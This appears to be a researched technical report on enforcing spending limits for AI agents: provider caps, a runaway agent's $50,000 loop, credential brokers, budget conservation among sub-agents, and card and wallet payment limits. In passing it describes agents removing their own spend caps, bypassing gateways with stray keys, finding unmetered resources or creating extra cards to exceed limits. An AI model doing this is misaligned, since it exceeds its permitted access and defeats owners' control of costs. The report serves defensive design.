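Every OpenAI API request reaches OpenAI's servers, so a limit there can cover requests that bypass the customer's gateway. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification and lets requests continue. A hard limit makes requests fail with an error until someone raises or removes the limit or the next month begins. The customer has to turn on the hard limit, and can apply it to one project or the whole organization.

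OpenAI assigns each organization a separate monthly usage limit. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, the company automatically moves organizations to higher usage tiers as they spend more, so this limit is a poor substitute for a cap that the customer sets.

Google Cloud calls its spending limit a spend cap. Nambi (2026) announced it in July as a public preview in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: two that provide AI models and two that run customers' code. Project owners can set a separate cap for Gemini models in Google's AI Studio. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, that cap has a delay of about ten minutes, and users are responsible for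 charges incurred during the delay.

| Limit | What it covers | What happens at the limit | Delay | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | One project or a whole organization | Requests fail with an error | OpenAI gives no figure but expects a slight overshoot | People who can manage the relevant settings |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One of four services in one project | New requests fail, but those in progress finish | Minutes for AI services | People with permission to manage spend caps for the project or billing account |
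| Gemini cap in AI Studio | Gemini use in one project | Requests stop | About ten minutes | Project owners |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed in September 2026 with monthly spend limits for projects. A project that reaches its limit "is paused for that month", according to the AWS announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*. AWS has so far released the feature to a limited number of customers.

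A Google Cloud spend cap does not stop charges for storage or for machines that are already running. If someone lifts a cap after it has taken effect, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its spend caps and restores any service they had blocked. Software can also manage spend caps through an API, so an agent with the right permissions could remove its own limit without breaking into anything. Companies give agents broad permissions when they use them to administer cloud accounts. These limits are tamperproof only if the agent cannot reach anything that has permission to change them, such as a browser where an administrator is logged in.

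The seller can also change what a limit does. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of its monthly cap for projects, which said that "subsequent API requests will be rejected" once usage passed the cap. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a later description in which the budget was only a "soft" threshold and requests would continue. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user interpreted the wording at that time as promising alerts and monitoring but no guaranteed stop. OpenAI has since introduced its current hard limits. A customer who relied on the 2024 setting and didn't follow these changes could have believed that the setting still blocked requests when it only sent alerts.

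### Fifty thousand dollars in an hour

Whether a spending limit blocks calls or only sends an alert would have mattered in an overrun reported by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which summarizes Mandiant's report. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, and no attacker was involved.

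The calls cost roughly $3.30 each, and the agent spent at least $830 a minute on average. At that rate, a $5,000 budget lasts six minutes. Google Cloud sends emails when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of a spend cap. Even if the emails arrived instantly, all three would come within those six minutes. The next table shows how much the agent would have spent under different controls, each set at $5,000, assuming a steady rate of spending.

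| Control | Total when the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Alert arrives at once, and a person stops the agent 20 minutes later | About $21,700 |
| Hard limit takes effect after ten minutes | About $13,300 |
| Gateway reserves each call's maximum cost before sending it | At most $5,000 |

Someone must notice an alert, work out which agent is responsible and have the authority to stop it. If the loop starts at night, this may take until morning. Alerts are still useful for slower problems and for deciding where to set a hard limit. An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may be signs of an attack. Such an alert can lead to an investigation, but it cannot keep spending below a fixed amount.

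The hard limit in the table overshoots by $8,300 because the seller's meter lags behind actual spending. If an agent can spend at most r dollars a minute and the limit takes effect d minutes late, the overshoot is at most r × d, plus the cost of requests still in progress at that point. Google Cloud advises customers to set a spend cap "slightly below" their absolute limit. If an agent spends $830 a minute and the cap takes effect ten minutes late, the cap would have to be more than $8,300 below the absolute limit, which is impossible when that limit is $5,000.

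Customers usually cannot shorten the delay d, but they can reduce the spending rate r. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to restrict the requests and tokens that a project can use over time. If such limits hold an agent's spending to $20 a minute and the seller's limit takes effect within ten minutes, the overshoot is at most $200 plus the cost of requests in progress. A customer who cannot afford to lose more than $1,000 should therefore set the limit somewhat below $800. This holds only if the rate limit covers every model and key that the agent can use and the delay never exceeds ten minutes. Google's ten-minute figure is approximate, so a cautious customer would allow for a longer delay.

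### Hard caps by default

Willison argues that every service that charges by use should have a hard cap by default, which customers could remove by ticking a prominent box that accepts responsibility for later charges. Coding agents make it easy for people to create software that runs up charges, often without understanding how the service bills them. Someone whose program goes wrong at midnight may not see the warning email until morning, and by then the program could have spent thousands of dollars more.

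The main objection to a hard cap is that it can take a live service offline. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than receive a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He is probably right about hobby projects, but a shop that takes more than $10,000 an hour through its website could lose far more from a day of errors than from the bill. A cap could also let an attacker shut down the shop by using up its budget.

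Giving the agent its own project and cap, separate from the live service, removes much of this objection. Google Cloud's spend cap blocks a service for everything in the same project, so an experimental agent that shares a project with a customer-facing application can use up the allowance for both. With separate projects, the application keeps running when the agent stops. This does not help when the agent is the live service, such as a customer support assistant. The company then needs a cap high enough for its busiest day, with smaller limits on individual runs so that one conversation cannot use up the whole allowance.

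A service can still go down without a cap. The accounting agent's loop disrupted live transactions as well as running up the bill. A hard cap is therefore a sensible default for new accounts, where the customer is least likely to have thought about whether to set one. A business that depends on constant availability can remove it.

### Making the enforcer the only way in

For a limit to be always invoked, the service must reject every credential except the enforcer's. Even if a company's gateway checks budgets flawlessly, an agent can bypass it with an old key from a developer's laptop if the provider still accepts that key.

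*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a design built around this condition, for agents that change cloud infrastructure. Suppose an agent needs to open a network port. It has no credentials to make the change itself, so it submits a proposal. A separate system checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate for that exact change. Another server, the broker, confirms that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and matches the request. The broker then obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and records the result.

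An agent that could call the cloud directly could bypass the certificates, so He and Yu require the cloud platform to reject every identity other than the broker's. On AWS, an organization-wide policy denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or from temporary sessions it created. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the agents' accounts can propose changes and observe protected resources but cannot create, update or delete them. Human administrators keep separate credentials for emergencies, which agents must never obtain.

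The design has no budget, but it could enforce one if each certificate stated the action's maximum cost and the broker reserved that amount before acting. The broker already takes a similar step to prevent certificate reuse. Before obtaining a credential, it records the certificate in a database that rejects duplicates. If the broker crashes when the change may already have happened, it treats the certificate as used unless it can establish otherwise, much as Zhang's runtime treats reservations.

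The temporary credentials that the broker obtains from AWS last at least 15 minutes. He and Yu restrict each one to particular actions and resources, which limits the damage if it leaks. But a credential that permits one paid call usually permits thousands of identical calls until it expires. A spending enforcer therefore has to keep the credential from the agent and make every call itself.

A company can apply the same design to a model provider by revoking every key except the gateway's and making sure that no agent can create another. Some routes to spending may still remain:

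- **A second key.** An agent may find a developer's personal key, or have permission to create a new one. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes intruders who tried to create more keys after stealing the first ones, and ran up more than $100,000 in charges. A provider's limit on the whole organization covers a second key in the same organization, but not a key that belongs to another customer.
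- **Another provider.** Each seller keeps its own total. A company with a $500 limit at each of three providers has a combined limit of $1,500, and no limit at all at a fourth.
- **A paid service reached through a tool.** A search company may bill for every query that an agent makes. The model's request to run the search passes through the gateway, but the search company's charge does not.

A firewall can close many of these routes by letting the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. The company then has to send calls to paid tools through the gateway too and give each tool a price, or the agent will lose access to them. Purchases also need limits on the card or wallet, because shops don't check with a model gateway before accepting payment. But a firewall covers only the connections its administrators thought of, and agents have found unmetered resources that nobody intended them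 to use.

Giving one server exclusive credentials also makes that server a more valuable target. Attackers have already exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). He and Yu's broker has about 4,200 lines of code, compared with 225 in the core of Khan's budget library. The broker's trusted computing base also includes a database, several signing keys and the cloud platform's own access controls. A company could examine the broker's code with some effort, but it has to take the platform's access controls on trust.

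### Who checks the seller's meter

When a provider enforces the limit, the same company measures usage and bills for it. The customer cannot inspect the software that counts tokens, so the verifiable condition fails from the customer's point of view. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* refers to past billing errors on the Gemini service, which gives some practical reason for concern.

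Google Cloud's spend caps can be hard to check from outside. To act quickly, Google Cloud generally compares the cap with an estimate based on list prices, before discounts and credits. Customers can see this estimate on the budget page but not in the cost reports, where actual costs can take more than a day to appear. A customer whose service stops therefore cannot immediately compare the estimate with itemized charges. For a customer with discounts, the estimate tends to be higher than the bill, so the cap may trigger early. If the estimate left out some usage, the cap would trigger late and the customer would pay the difference.

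A gateway keeps a second record of usage, so the customer can compare the gateway's count of requests and visible tokens with the provider's invoice to find duplicated charges or wrong prices. The comparison cannot confirm the number of hidden reasoning tokens, because the gateway copies that number from the provider's usage report. If the report is wrong, the gateway's record and the invoice will contain the same error.

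Customers can also test a seller's limit by creating a project with a $5 cap, spending past it and noting when requests begin to fail. This shows cheaply whether the limit is hard and roughly how late it takes effect. But the test covers only one level of traffic on one day, well short of the completeness that Anderson required. A customer who tested OpenAI's project cap in 2024 would have had to repeat the test after the rules changed.

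When customers pay for the overshoot, sellers also have little direct financial reason to shorten the delay. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks for prepaid credit like that of OpenAI and Anthropic, with requests rejected as soon as the balance runs out. Prepayment can limit the customer's loss to the deposit without making the meter more accurate, but only if the seller does not bill for use beyond the balance.

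## Budgets divided among sub-agents

An agent with a large task often creates other agents, called workers, to do parts of it. A research agent might start one worker to search the web, another to analyse the results and a third to write the report. When an agent delegates part of the task, it also hands over part of the budget, so one cap becomes several. With $10 to spend, the research agent might keep $1 and give each worker $3, which the worker can divide again.

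A simpler design keeps one shared record, from which every worker reserves money before each call. This works while every worker can reach the record, but one worker can use up everybody's money. Separate budgets prevent this if the workers together never receive more than the parent had and no worker spends more than it received. Published designs are much better at controlling what workers receive than what they spend.

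### A reported $47,000 loop

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a research system made of four agents. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. The system had no budget limit, no stopping rule and no live monitoring of costs. Ye and Tan's only source for this story, including the $47,000 figure, is a November 2025 article by T. Kusireddy on the website Tech Startups, under a headline about "AI agents horror stories". They do not name the team behind the system.

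If the figures are right, the loop cost about $4,300 a day, or $3 a minute, far less than the accounting agent in Mandiant's report. Even a crude counter that adds up the cost after each call would have been enough for a loop this slow. At the average rate, a $500 cap would have stopped the agents within three hours if it had counted both agents' spending together.

### The conservation law

Ye and Tan give each agent a contract that states its task, tools, resource limits, time limit and criteria for success. An agent that delegates work writes smaller contracts for its workers, and these must obey a conservation law. If the parent has a budget B and gives its workers b₁, b₂ and so on, then

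b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The law applies to each resource separately, so spare tokens cannot make up for a shortage of web searches. It also applies at every level of delegation. A worker with 40,000 tokens can give its helpers at most 40,000 in total, so delegating further cannot enlarge the original budget.

Ye and Tan suggest that the parent hold back 10 to 15% of its budget for coordination and surprises. The parent can divide the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job, or according to what the workers request, within limits. When a worker finishes, its unused budget goes into a common pool. Suppose a parent with 100,000 tokens holds back 10,000 and gives three workers 30,000 each. If one worker finishes after using 12,000, the pool grows from 10,000 to 28,000, and the parent can give some of that to a worker that is running short.

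The paper also states a stronger form of the law, that the agents' total *use* never exceeds B. A parent can guarantee the limit on allocations by subtracting correctly, but guaranteeing the limit on use also requires every worker to stay within its share.

### No violations, and an overrun of 16,000 tokens

Ye and Tan tested the conservation law on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyser and a reporter working in sequence. The three shared 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. None of the 50 runs violated the law, but in one run an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

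Both results can be true because the violation count covers only what the parent allocated. The software checks the allocations when it creates the workers, and a program that subtracts correctly will pass that check every time. The limit on use depends on a monitor that runs between actions, so it can detect an overrun only after the call that caused it. If the agent had used 39,000 tokens, for example, one more call of 17,000 would have brought the total to 56,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their contracts cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, and see the main benefit in stopping the calls that follow.

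An overrun by one worker can also break the parent's cap. If the other two workers had held the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the total would have reached 116,000, although the allocations never exceeded 100,000. Holding back 10 to 15% would not have covered the extra 16,000 tokens. Each worker can overshoot by one call, so the possible overshoot grows with the number of workers unless each one reserves the most tokens a call could use before making it.

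Another of their experiments resembles the $47,000 loop more closely. One agent wrote code and another tested it and sent it back for revision, on 70 programming problems. Without a contract, the pair could go through up to six rounds and used 34,606 tokens on average. With a contract that allowed three rounds and 50,000 tokens, they used 3,461 on average. They also solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The token cap probably contributed little to the reduction in tokens, since average use was 7% of the cap. The reduction more likely came from the lower limit on rounds and from prompts that told the agents how much budget remained.

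### Checking the plan before any call

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking coding agents' allocations before the first model call. The system draws up a plan of which agents will run and what each may use. It then goes through the plan once and rejects it if any group of workers together has more than its parent. In the paper's example, an orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, divides six resources among three workers.

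| Resource | Orchestrator's budget | Workers' budgets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 30 | 15, 5 and 10 | 30 |
| Calls | 100 | 50, 15 and 35 | 100 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 100,000, 10,000 and 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Seconds | 300 | 120, 30 and 60 | 210 |
| Retries | 5 | 2, 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Handoffs | 3 | 1, 0 and 1 | 2 |

The workers' total for each resource is within the orchestrator's budget, so the plan passes. But the plan gives the workers all 30 iterations, 100 calls and five retries, which leaves none for the orchestrator. The paper's formal rule also counts the orchestrator's own use, and under that rule the plan is safe only if the orchestrator makes no calls.

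Talluri and colleagues prove that total use stays within the original budget however often the agents retry. The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget, and that a separate tracker keeps each agent within its share during the run. Model calls use varying amounts, and in that case the guarantee covers only expected use, so a particular run can still go over. The check takes little compute and catches plans that allocate more than the budget, but it would not have stopped the agent that used 56,000 tokens, because that agent's allocation was valid.

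Talluri and colleagues contrast their approach with *Agent Contracts*, which they describe as enforcing conservation only at runtime, after agents have consumed resources. That is a little unfair, because Ye and Tan check each allocation when the orchestrator delegates, before the worker starts. Only their check on use comes later, and Talluri and colleagues also leave that check to a tracker that runs alongside the agents.

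### Three payments from a grant of two

Even if every allocation is correct and every worker reserves before it spends, a lost message can let spending exceed the cap. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls this the settlement gap. In its example, a user authorizes two payments, and a coordinator assigns one to worker A and one to worker B.

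| Event | Payments the record shows as available | Payments the record shows as spent | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator gives A and B one payment each | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting, declares A dead and refunds its unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded unit and pays again | 0 | 2 | 2 |
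| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The final record shows two payments from a grant of two, so it looks correct. The controller made the refund by mistake, because it treated the lack of a reply as proof that A's payment had failed when the request was only slow.

A longer timeout makes the mistake rarer but cannot rule it out. When the timeout expires, the controller cannot tell whether the payment service never received the request or carried it out and lost the reply. A refund is safe only if the service never received the request.

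Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service detect a repeated request and avoid charging twice. This would help if A's controller resent the same request, but B's second payment is a new request with its own key, so the service would not reject it as a duplicate.

### Keeping uncertain payments on the books

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol in which money can become available again only on evidence. It has four parts.

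**Exclusive credits.** The budget consists of credits, each with one owner at a time. Delegating a credit removes it from the parent's record and adds it to the worker's. This resembles Khan's move-only budgets, but databases can enforce the rule across several machines and a compiler cannot. If the parent and worker use different databases, neither can spend the credit while it is in transit. A single register records either that the worker accepted the credit or that the parent cancelled the transfer, never both, and a timeout does not count as a cancellation.

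Exclusive ownership also prevents double counting when branches of a task rejoin. Suppose two workers pass their results to the same reviewer, and both report the same $5 credit. A program that adds up the reported balances would give the reviewer $10. The protocol merges credits only if they have no units in common, and removes the originals in the same step.

To make a payment, A first moves one unit from available to reserved in its database and records the exact payment, the recipient, the maximum charge and a permanent key for the operation. In a separate step, it moves the unit from reserved to quarantined and stores a signed permit. A may send the request to the payment gateway only after both steps are saved to disk. The gateway checks the permit before accepting the request. If it has already accepted a request with that key, it returns the stored answer and does not pay again.

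The two steps make it possible to determine which units are safe to release after a crash. A unit that is still reserved belongs to a request that cannot have left the machine, so the database can release it. A quarantined unit may belong to a real payment, so software that released all pending reservations on restart could make spent units available again.

A quarantined unit stays charged through timeouts, crashes and broken connections. When no reply arrives, a component called the reconciler queries the gateway for the outcome of the operation with that key.

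The database settles each operation using a signed receipt that states the actual charge. It records that amount as spent and releases the rest of the reservation. If an operation reserved $10 and three calls, and the receipt shows $7.30 and one call, then $2.70 and two calls become available again. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing, and the database rejects a different receipt for the same operation.

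Returning the whole reservation requires a signed certificate that the payment never happened and never will. To issue one, the gateway must first install a fence, which makes it refuse new requests from the old generation of the credit. It must also confirm that it never accepted this request, because a payment it accepted before installing the fence may still go through. If no evidence arrives, an administrator can permanently write off the unit.

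Zhang's runtime follows a similar rule on one machine. Zhu and Wang apply it to budgets that move between machines.

### The ledger for the example

At every moment, each unit of the budget is in exactly one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

"Committed" means spent according to a receipt, and "forfeited" means written off. Zhu and Wang give the equation and the example separately. Applying the equation to the two payments gives the ledger below, in which every row adds up to two.

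| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator receives the grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It sends one credit to each worker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both workers accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays and its receipt arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's request becomes ready to send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
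| The reply gets lost and the timeout passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The timeout changes nothing. If B now asks to pay again, its database refuses, because no unit is available. What happens next depends on the evidence about A's payment:

- If a receipt shows that the payment went through, the unit becomes committed, and the ledger shows two payments made.
- If the gateway certifies that the payment never happened and never will, the unit becomes available again, and the coordinator can arrange its transfer to B.
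- If nobody can find out, the unit stays in quarantine or an administrator forfeits it.

There are never more than two payments, but the equation alone cannot guarantee this. The faulty record also balanced, with two units issued and two spent, although three payments took place. Zhu and Wang therefore require every real payment to correspond to exactly one operation in the ledger whose units are quarantined, committed or forfeited. The timeout refund violated this requirement because A's payment went through after its unit had gone to B.

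### When workers lose contact

If workers may lose contact with each other and must still be able to spend, the coordinator has to divide the budget in advance. Zhu and Wang prove that, under these conditions, it cannot safely leave some money unassigned for whichever worker needs it.

Suppose workers A and B share a budget with one unassigned payment left, and the connection between them fails. If only one worker has a payment to make, it must be able to approve that payment from its own records. If both have payments to make, each has the same information it would have if it were the only one, so both approve, and they make two payments when the budget allowed only one.

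The argument holds even if every machine works and no files are lost. It also holds if the workers choose at random, because if each can approve on its own, there is some chance that both will. To prevent an overshoot, a designer can assign the unit to one side beforehand or make both sides wait until the connection returns. Otherwise, if k groups of workers lose contact with each other and each may use the whole unassigned remainder r, the overshoot can reach (k − 1) × r.

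### The cost in stranded budget

Assigning money in advance leaves some of it with workers that don't need it. If a parent divides $10 equally among ten workers and only three have work to do, $7 goes unused. A call that might cost $1.50 cannot run, because no worker has more than $1. Khan's three-way split had the same problem on one machine, where each share was too small for a single call. The parent can move money between workers while the connections work, but a worker that is cut off can spend only what it has left.

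Quarantine ties up more money. Suppose a worker makes 100 calls that cost 30 cents each and reserves $1.50 for each one. If two replies go missing and the seller has no way to look up old requests, $3 stays in quarantine indefinitely, which is enough to pay for ten calls. Zhu and Wang recommend dividing money by expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places, and, for the largest payments, using services that allow past requests to be looked up.

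A hostile worker can also tie up money deliberately by starting operations and withholding the evidence needed to settle them. It cannot exceed its own share this way, but it can make that share unusable. If it can keep drawing on a common pool, it can tie up that money too. Capping how much each worker may reserve limits the damage.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

The guarantees rest on handwritten proofs about an abstract version of the protocol. Zhu and Wang also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. Their settlement model, with two units of budget and two workers, reached 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. A second version in JavaScript reached the same number. Another model, of splitting and merging credits, had four units and only 21 states.

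These models are tiny, but the settlement gap can arise with only two units and two workers. When Zhu and Wang put the timeout refund back into the model, the checker found the unsafe refund within a few steps. A harder problem is that the settlement model gives each unit exactly one location by construction, so it cannot represent a unit with two owners. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and rely on the handwritten proof to show that settlement never duplicates a unit.

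They also built a prototype from two programs, one for the budget and one for the gateway, each with its own database. Across ten scenarios, the test killed a program nine times at awkward moments, such as just before or just after it saved a reservation. A separate checker found no violations in these scenarios and detected the overspending in a version with timeout refunds. The tests used no language model or real payment provider. The prototype does not transfer credits between databases or merge them, so the evidence for those features comes from the proofs and the small models.

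Both authors work for Accentrust, a company that develops governance technology for agents. They have not released the test code, so others can check the proofs but cannot yet repeat the tests.

### Judging divided budgets as a reference monitor

Zhu and Wang assume complete mediation in their proofs, meaning that no agent can reach a paid service with credentials, or by a route, outside the protocol. A company has to ensure this by other means, such as the exclusive credentials in He and Yu's design. Otherwise the ledger can balance while agents run up charges it doesn't record. Ye and Tan's monitor and the tracker in the coding system depend on the same assumption, because they can count only the actions they observe.

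The protocol does better at resisting tampering. A worker can propose payments, but it cannot create credits, sign receipts or record a timeout as a refund. Instructions planted in a web page may cause a worker to waste its share, but an attacker cannot duplicate that share without also forging signatures or writing to the databases. The coordinator's language model needs no special trust either, because the databases enforce the split regardless of what the model requests.

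Verification is the weak point. The trusted computing base includes the issuer that creates the grant, the controllers that divide it, the databases, the gateway, the authority that signs receipts and the reconciler. A designer can remove the controllers and the reconciler from this list if the databases or the gateway recheck all their work. The rest still spans several machines and includes ordinary database software. The proofs carry over to a real system only if every operation in the code matches a step in the abstract protocol, and Zhu and Wang have not fully shown this for their own prototype. The check by Talluri and colleagues is far easier to verify because it only adds up the numbers in a plan, but it gives correspondingly little assurance about what the agents will spend.

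Like Khan's counter, the protocol depends on charges staying within the reserved maximum and on receipts stating the full charge. The equation also covers only one grant at a time, so if an issuer mistakenly signs two $500 grants for the same task, it has authorized $1,000 and both ledgers will still balance.

Many teams need only part of this protocol. If all the workers can reach one ledger, that ledger can reserve money for every call and keep uncertain charges counted against the budget, so workers don't need to transfer or merge credits. A worker that loses contact with the ledger has to stop spending, which only causes a delay for most research and coding tasks.

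## Payment limits for agents that buy things

The institution that moves the money is the obvious one to enforce an agent's payment limit. A card issuer or a well-designed wallet can decline a payment regardless of what the agent's software does.

Suppose an office gives an agent $100 a day for supplies, and the agent wants to buy a $60 printer cartridge. The office could use signed purchase permissions under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the spending controls on a payment card, or a cryptocurrency wallet whose code enforces an allowance. All three can check that $60 is less than $100. They differ more in who adds up the day's purchases.

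### Three valid payments that break the limit

People use "a $100 limit" for two different rules. A ceiling compares each payment with $100, while a running total compares everything the agent has spent that day, including the current payment, with $100. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, orders the cartridge three times, and then orders $40 of paper the same day, a ceiling checks the paper order as a $40 payment, while a running total adds the $40 to the price of the three cartridges.

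| Order | $100 ceiling on each payment | $100 running total for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridge, $60 | Allowed, total $60 | Allowed, total $60 |
| Cartridge again, $60 | Allowed, total $120 | Refused, total $60 |
| Cartridge again, $60 | Allowed, total $180 | Refused, total $60 |
| Paper, $40 | Allowed, total $220 | Allowed, total $100 |

Every payment under the ceiling is valid, but the office still spends $220. With a ceiling of c per payment, n payments can cost up to n × c.

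Spending ceilings are attractive because a seller can check one without contacting anyone. Zhu and Wang discuss AIP, a system of signed credentials, called identity tokens, that state who an agent is and what it may do. An AIP token can include a dollar budget, which cannot increase when one agent passes authority to another. But the budget is a ceiling for each token, so the software that runs the agents still has to add up their spending. A shop can confirm that a $60 purchase is within a token's budget without knowing that two other shops have already accepted the same token.

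Card issuers offer both rules as separate settings. The payments company Stripe lets a company limit spending per authorization, per day or both (*Issuing spending controls*), and Airwallex, another issuer, makes the same distinction. A company that sets only the per-authorization limit gets the outcome shown in the middle column of the table.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away. The steps for buying the cartridge would be as follows.

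1. The agent drafts two mandates, one about the goods and one about the payment. The office manager reads them on a screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved, and signs them. They name the agent's signing key, so that a thief without the key cannot use them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed record of the contents and the price.
3. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for this basket and its $60 price.
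4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and the manager's payment conditions. It then releases a payment credential for the purchase.
5. The shop checks the basket against the manager's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket. Both return signed receipts.

AP2 has no setting that limits spending to $100 a day. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a mandate can have a budget, but it covers the mandate's whole life and never resets. A separate setting can restrict the agent to one payment a day. With a $100 ceiling on each payment, this would keep each day within the limit, but the agent could not buy the cartridge and the paper from different shops on the same day. To allow several purchases a day, the manager would have to sign a new $100 mandate for each day, perhaps a week's worth at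 a time.

Whoever checks the budget must add each new payment to the earlier ones under the same mandate. The credential provider is the natural party to keep this total because it must check all the payment conditions, but AP2 does not assign the task to a single party. A mandate can also allow several payment methods. If the agent pays $60 by card through one provider and $60 from a bank account through another, each provider may record a total of only $60 and approve the payment.

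A mandate without a budget has no running total. AP2's sample payment mandate for a pair of $199 sneakers has a ceiling of $200 and no budget. An attacker who controls the agent could try to order the sneakers twice, for a total of $398, and each payment would be under the ceiling. AP2 lists this threat as "double spend". The agent must not sign a second payment until a receipt shows that the first one failed, but the companies handling the payment "MAY" reject the duplicate and are not required to.

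That rule applies to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This may be a mistake, since the same document tells implementers to treat every language model as a potential attacker. The document also suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each mandate before signing it with the agent's key. The agent then cannot sign a duplicate unless it obtains the key or alters that code.

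Once the manager has signed, the agent cannot change the amount without invalidating the signature. But the agent writes the first draft, so it could propose $1,000 and the manager might not notice. AP2 protects the stated limit well, but it protects the running total only if the credential provider tracks that total.

Complete mediation fails if the agent has another way to pay. When a shop does not support mandates, AP2 allows the agent to use an ordinary checkout instead, where a card saved in the agent's browser would work without a mandate. Verification is also difficult, because several companies may each write their own checks, and the documentation is unclear about units. Payment amounts are in whole cents, but the budget has no stated unit and its example is "1000.00". If an office writes 10000, meaning cents, and the provider reads it as dollars, a $100 budget becomes $10,000.

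### Limits on a payment card

When an agent pays by card, the card issuer can keep the total itself. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes virtual cards that give each agent its own limits. When the agent enters its card number, the shop's request travels through the card network to Stripe. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* explains that Stripe checks the available balance, the card's status and the spending limits. It can then ask the office's server for a decision. If everything passes, Stripe approves the authorization and holds $60, which the shop collects later (called capture).

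The daily total counts both authorizations and captures, so a second $60 order should fail. But Stripe adds up spending only on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. If the agent sends all three cartridge orders within a few seconds, Stripe may check each one against a total of zero and approve them all, and the office would pay $180. Khan found the same race condition in a counter without a lock.

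The office can close this gap by keeping an exact total on its own server and reserving each amount before approving it. Stripe applies its own controls first, so the server can make the limit stricter but not looser. By default the server has two seconds to respond, after which Stripe follows the office's timeout settings. The office should set those to decline, because otherwise a server crash could leave only Stripe's delayed total to limit spending.

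Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 5 p.m. in California in summer. An agent with a $100 daily limit could spend $100 at 4:59 p.m. and another $100 at 5:01. Any daily limit with a fixed reset time allows up to twice the limit within 24 hours, so an office that can't afford to spend more than $100 in any 24 hours would need a $50 limit.

An agent that holds only the card number cannot change its spending limit, but one with the office's Stripe API key may be able to raise it with one request. This risk is realistic because Stripe suggests using agents to monitor budgets and freeze suspicious cards, which requires access to the account. With the necessary permissions, an agent can also create cards and cardholders. A cardholder's limit covers all of that person's cards, but not the cards of a new cardholder. Each new card without its own limit gets a default of $500 a day,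 so an agent that creates three cardholders with one card each could spend $1,500 a day.

A card limit is therefore tamperproof only if the agent has no administrative access. Complete mediation holds for most payments on the card, but not all. For example, if Stripe doesn't respond to the network in time, the network may approve a payment itself, and the shop may collect money that Stripe never held. The office also has to trust Stripe's software without verifying it, as it would a model provider's meter.

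### An allowance in a wallet's code

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase offers a smart contract that lets the owner of a wallet give someone else an allowance, and it lists payments by agents as one use. The office could keep its money in USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, and sign a permission for the agent to spend 100 USDC every 24 hours.

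When the agent requests 60 USDC, the contract checks the request against the allowance and the amount already used. According to Base, a blockchain network on which the contract runs, the contract keeps a record of cumulative spending in the current period. After the first payment the record is 60, so the contract rejects a second request for 60 but would allow one for 40. The blockchain processes transactions in order and completes the check and the update together, which prevents the race that affects Stripe's total. The exact amount is also available to the contract before it pays, so it needs no estimate.

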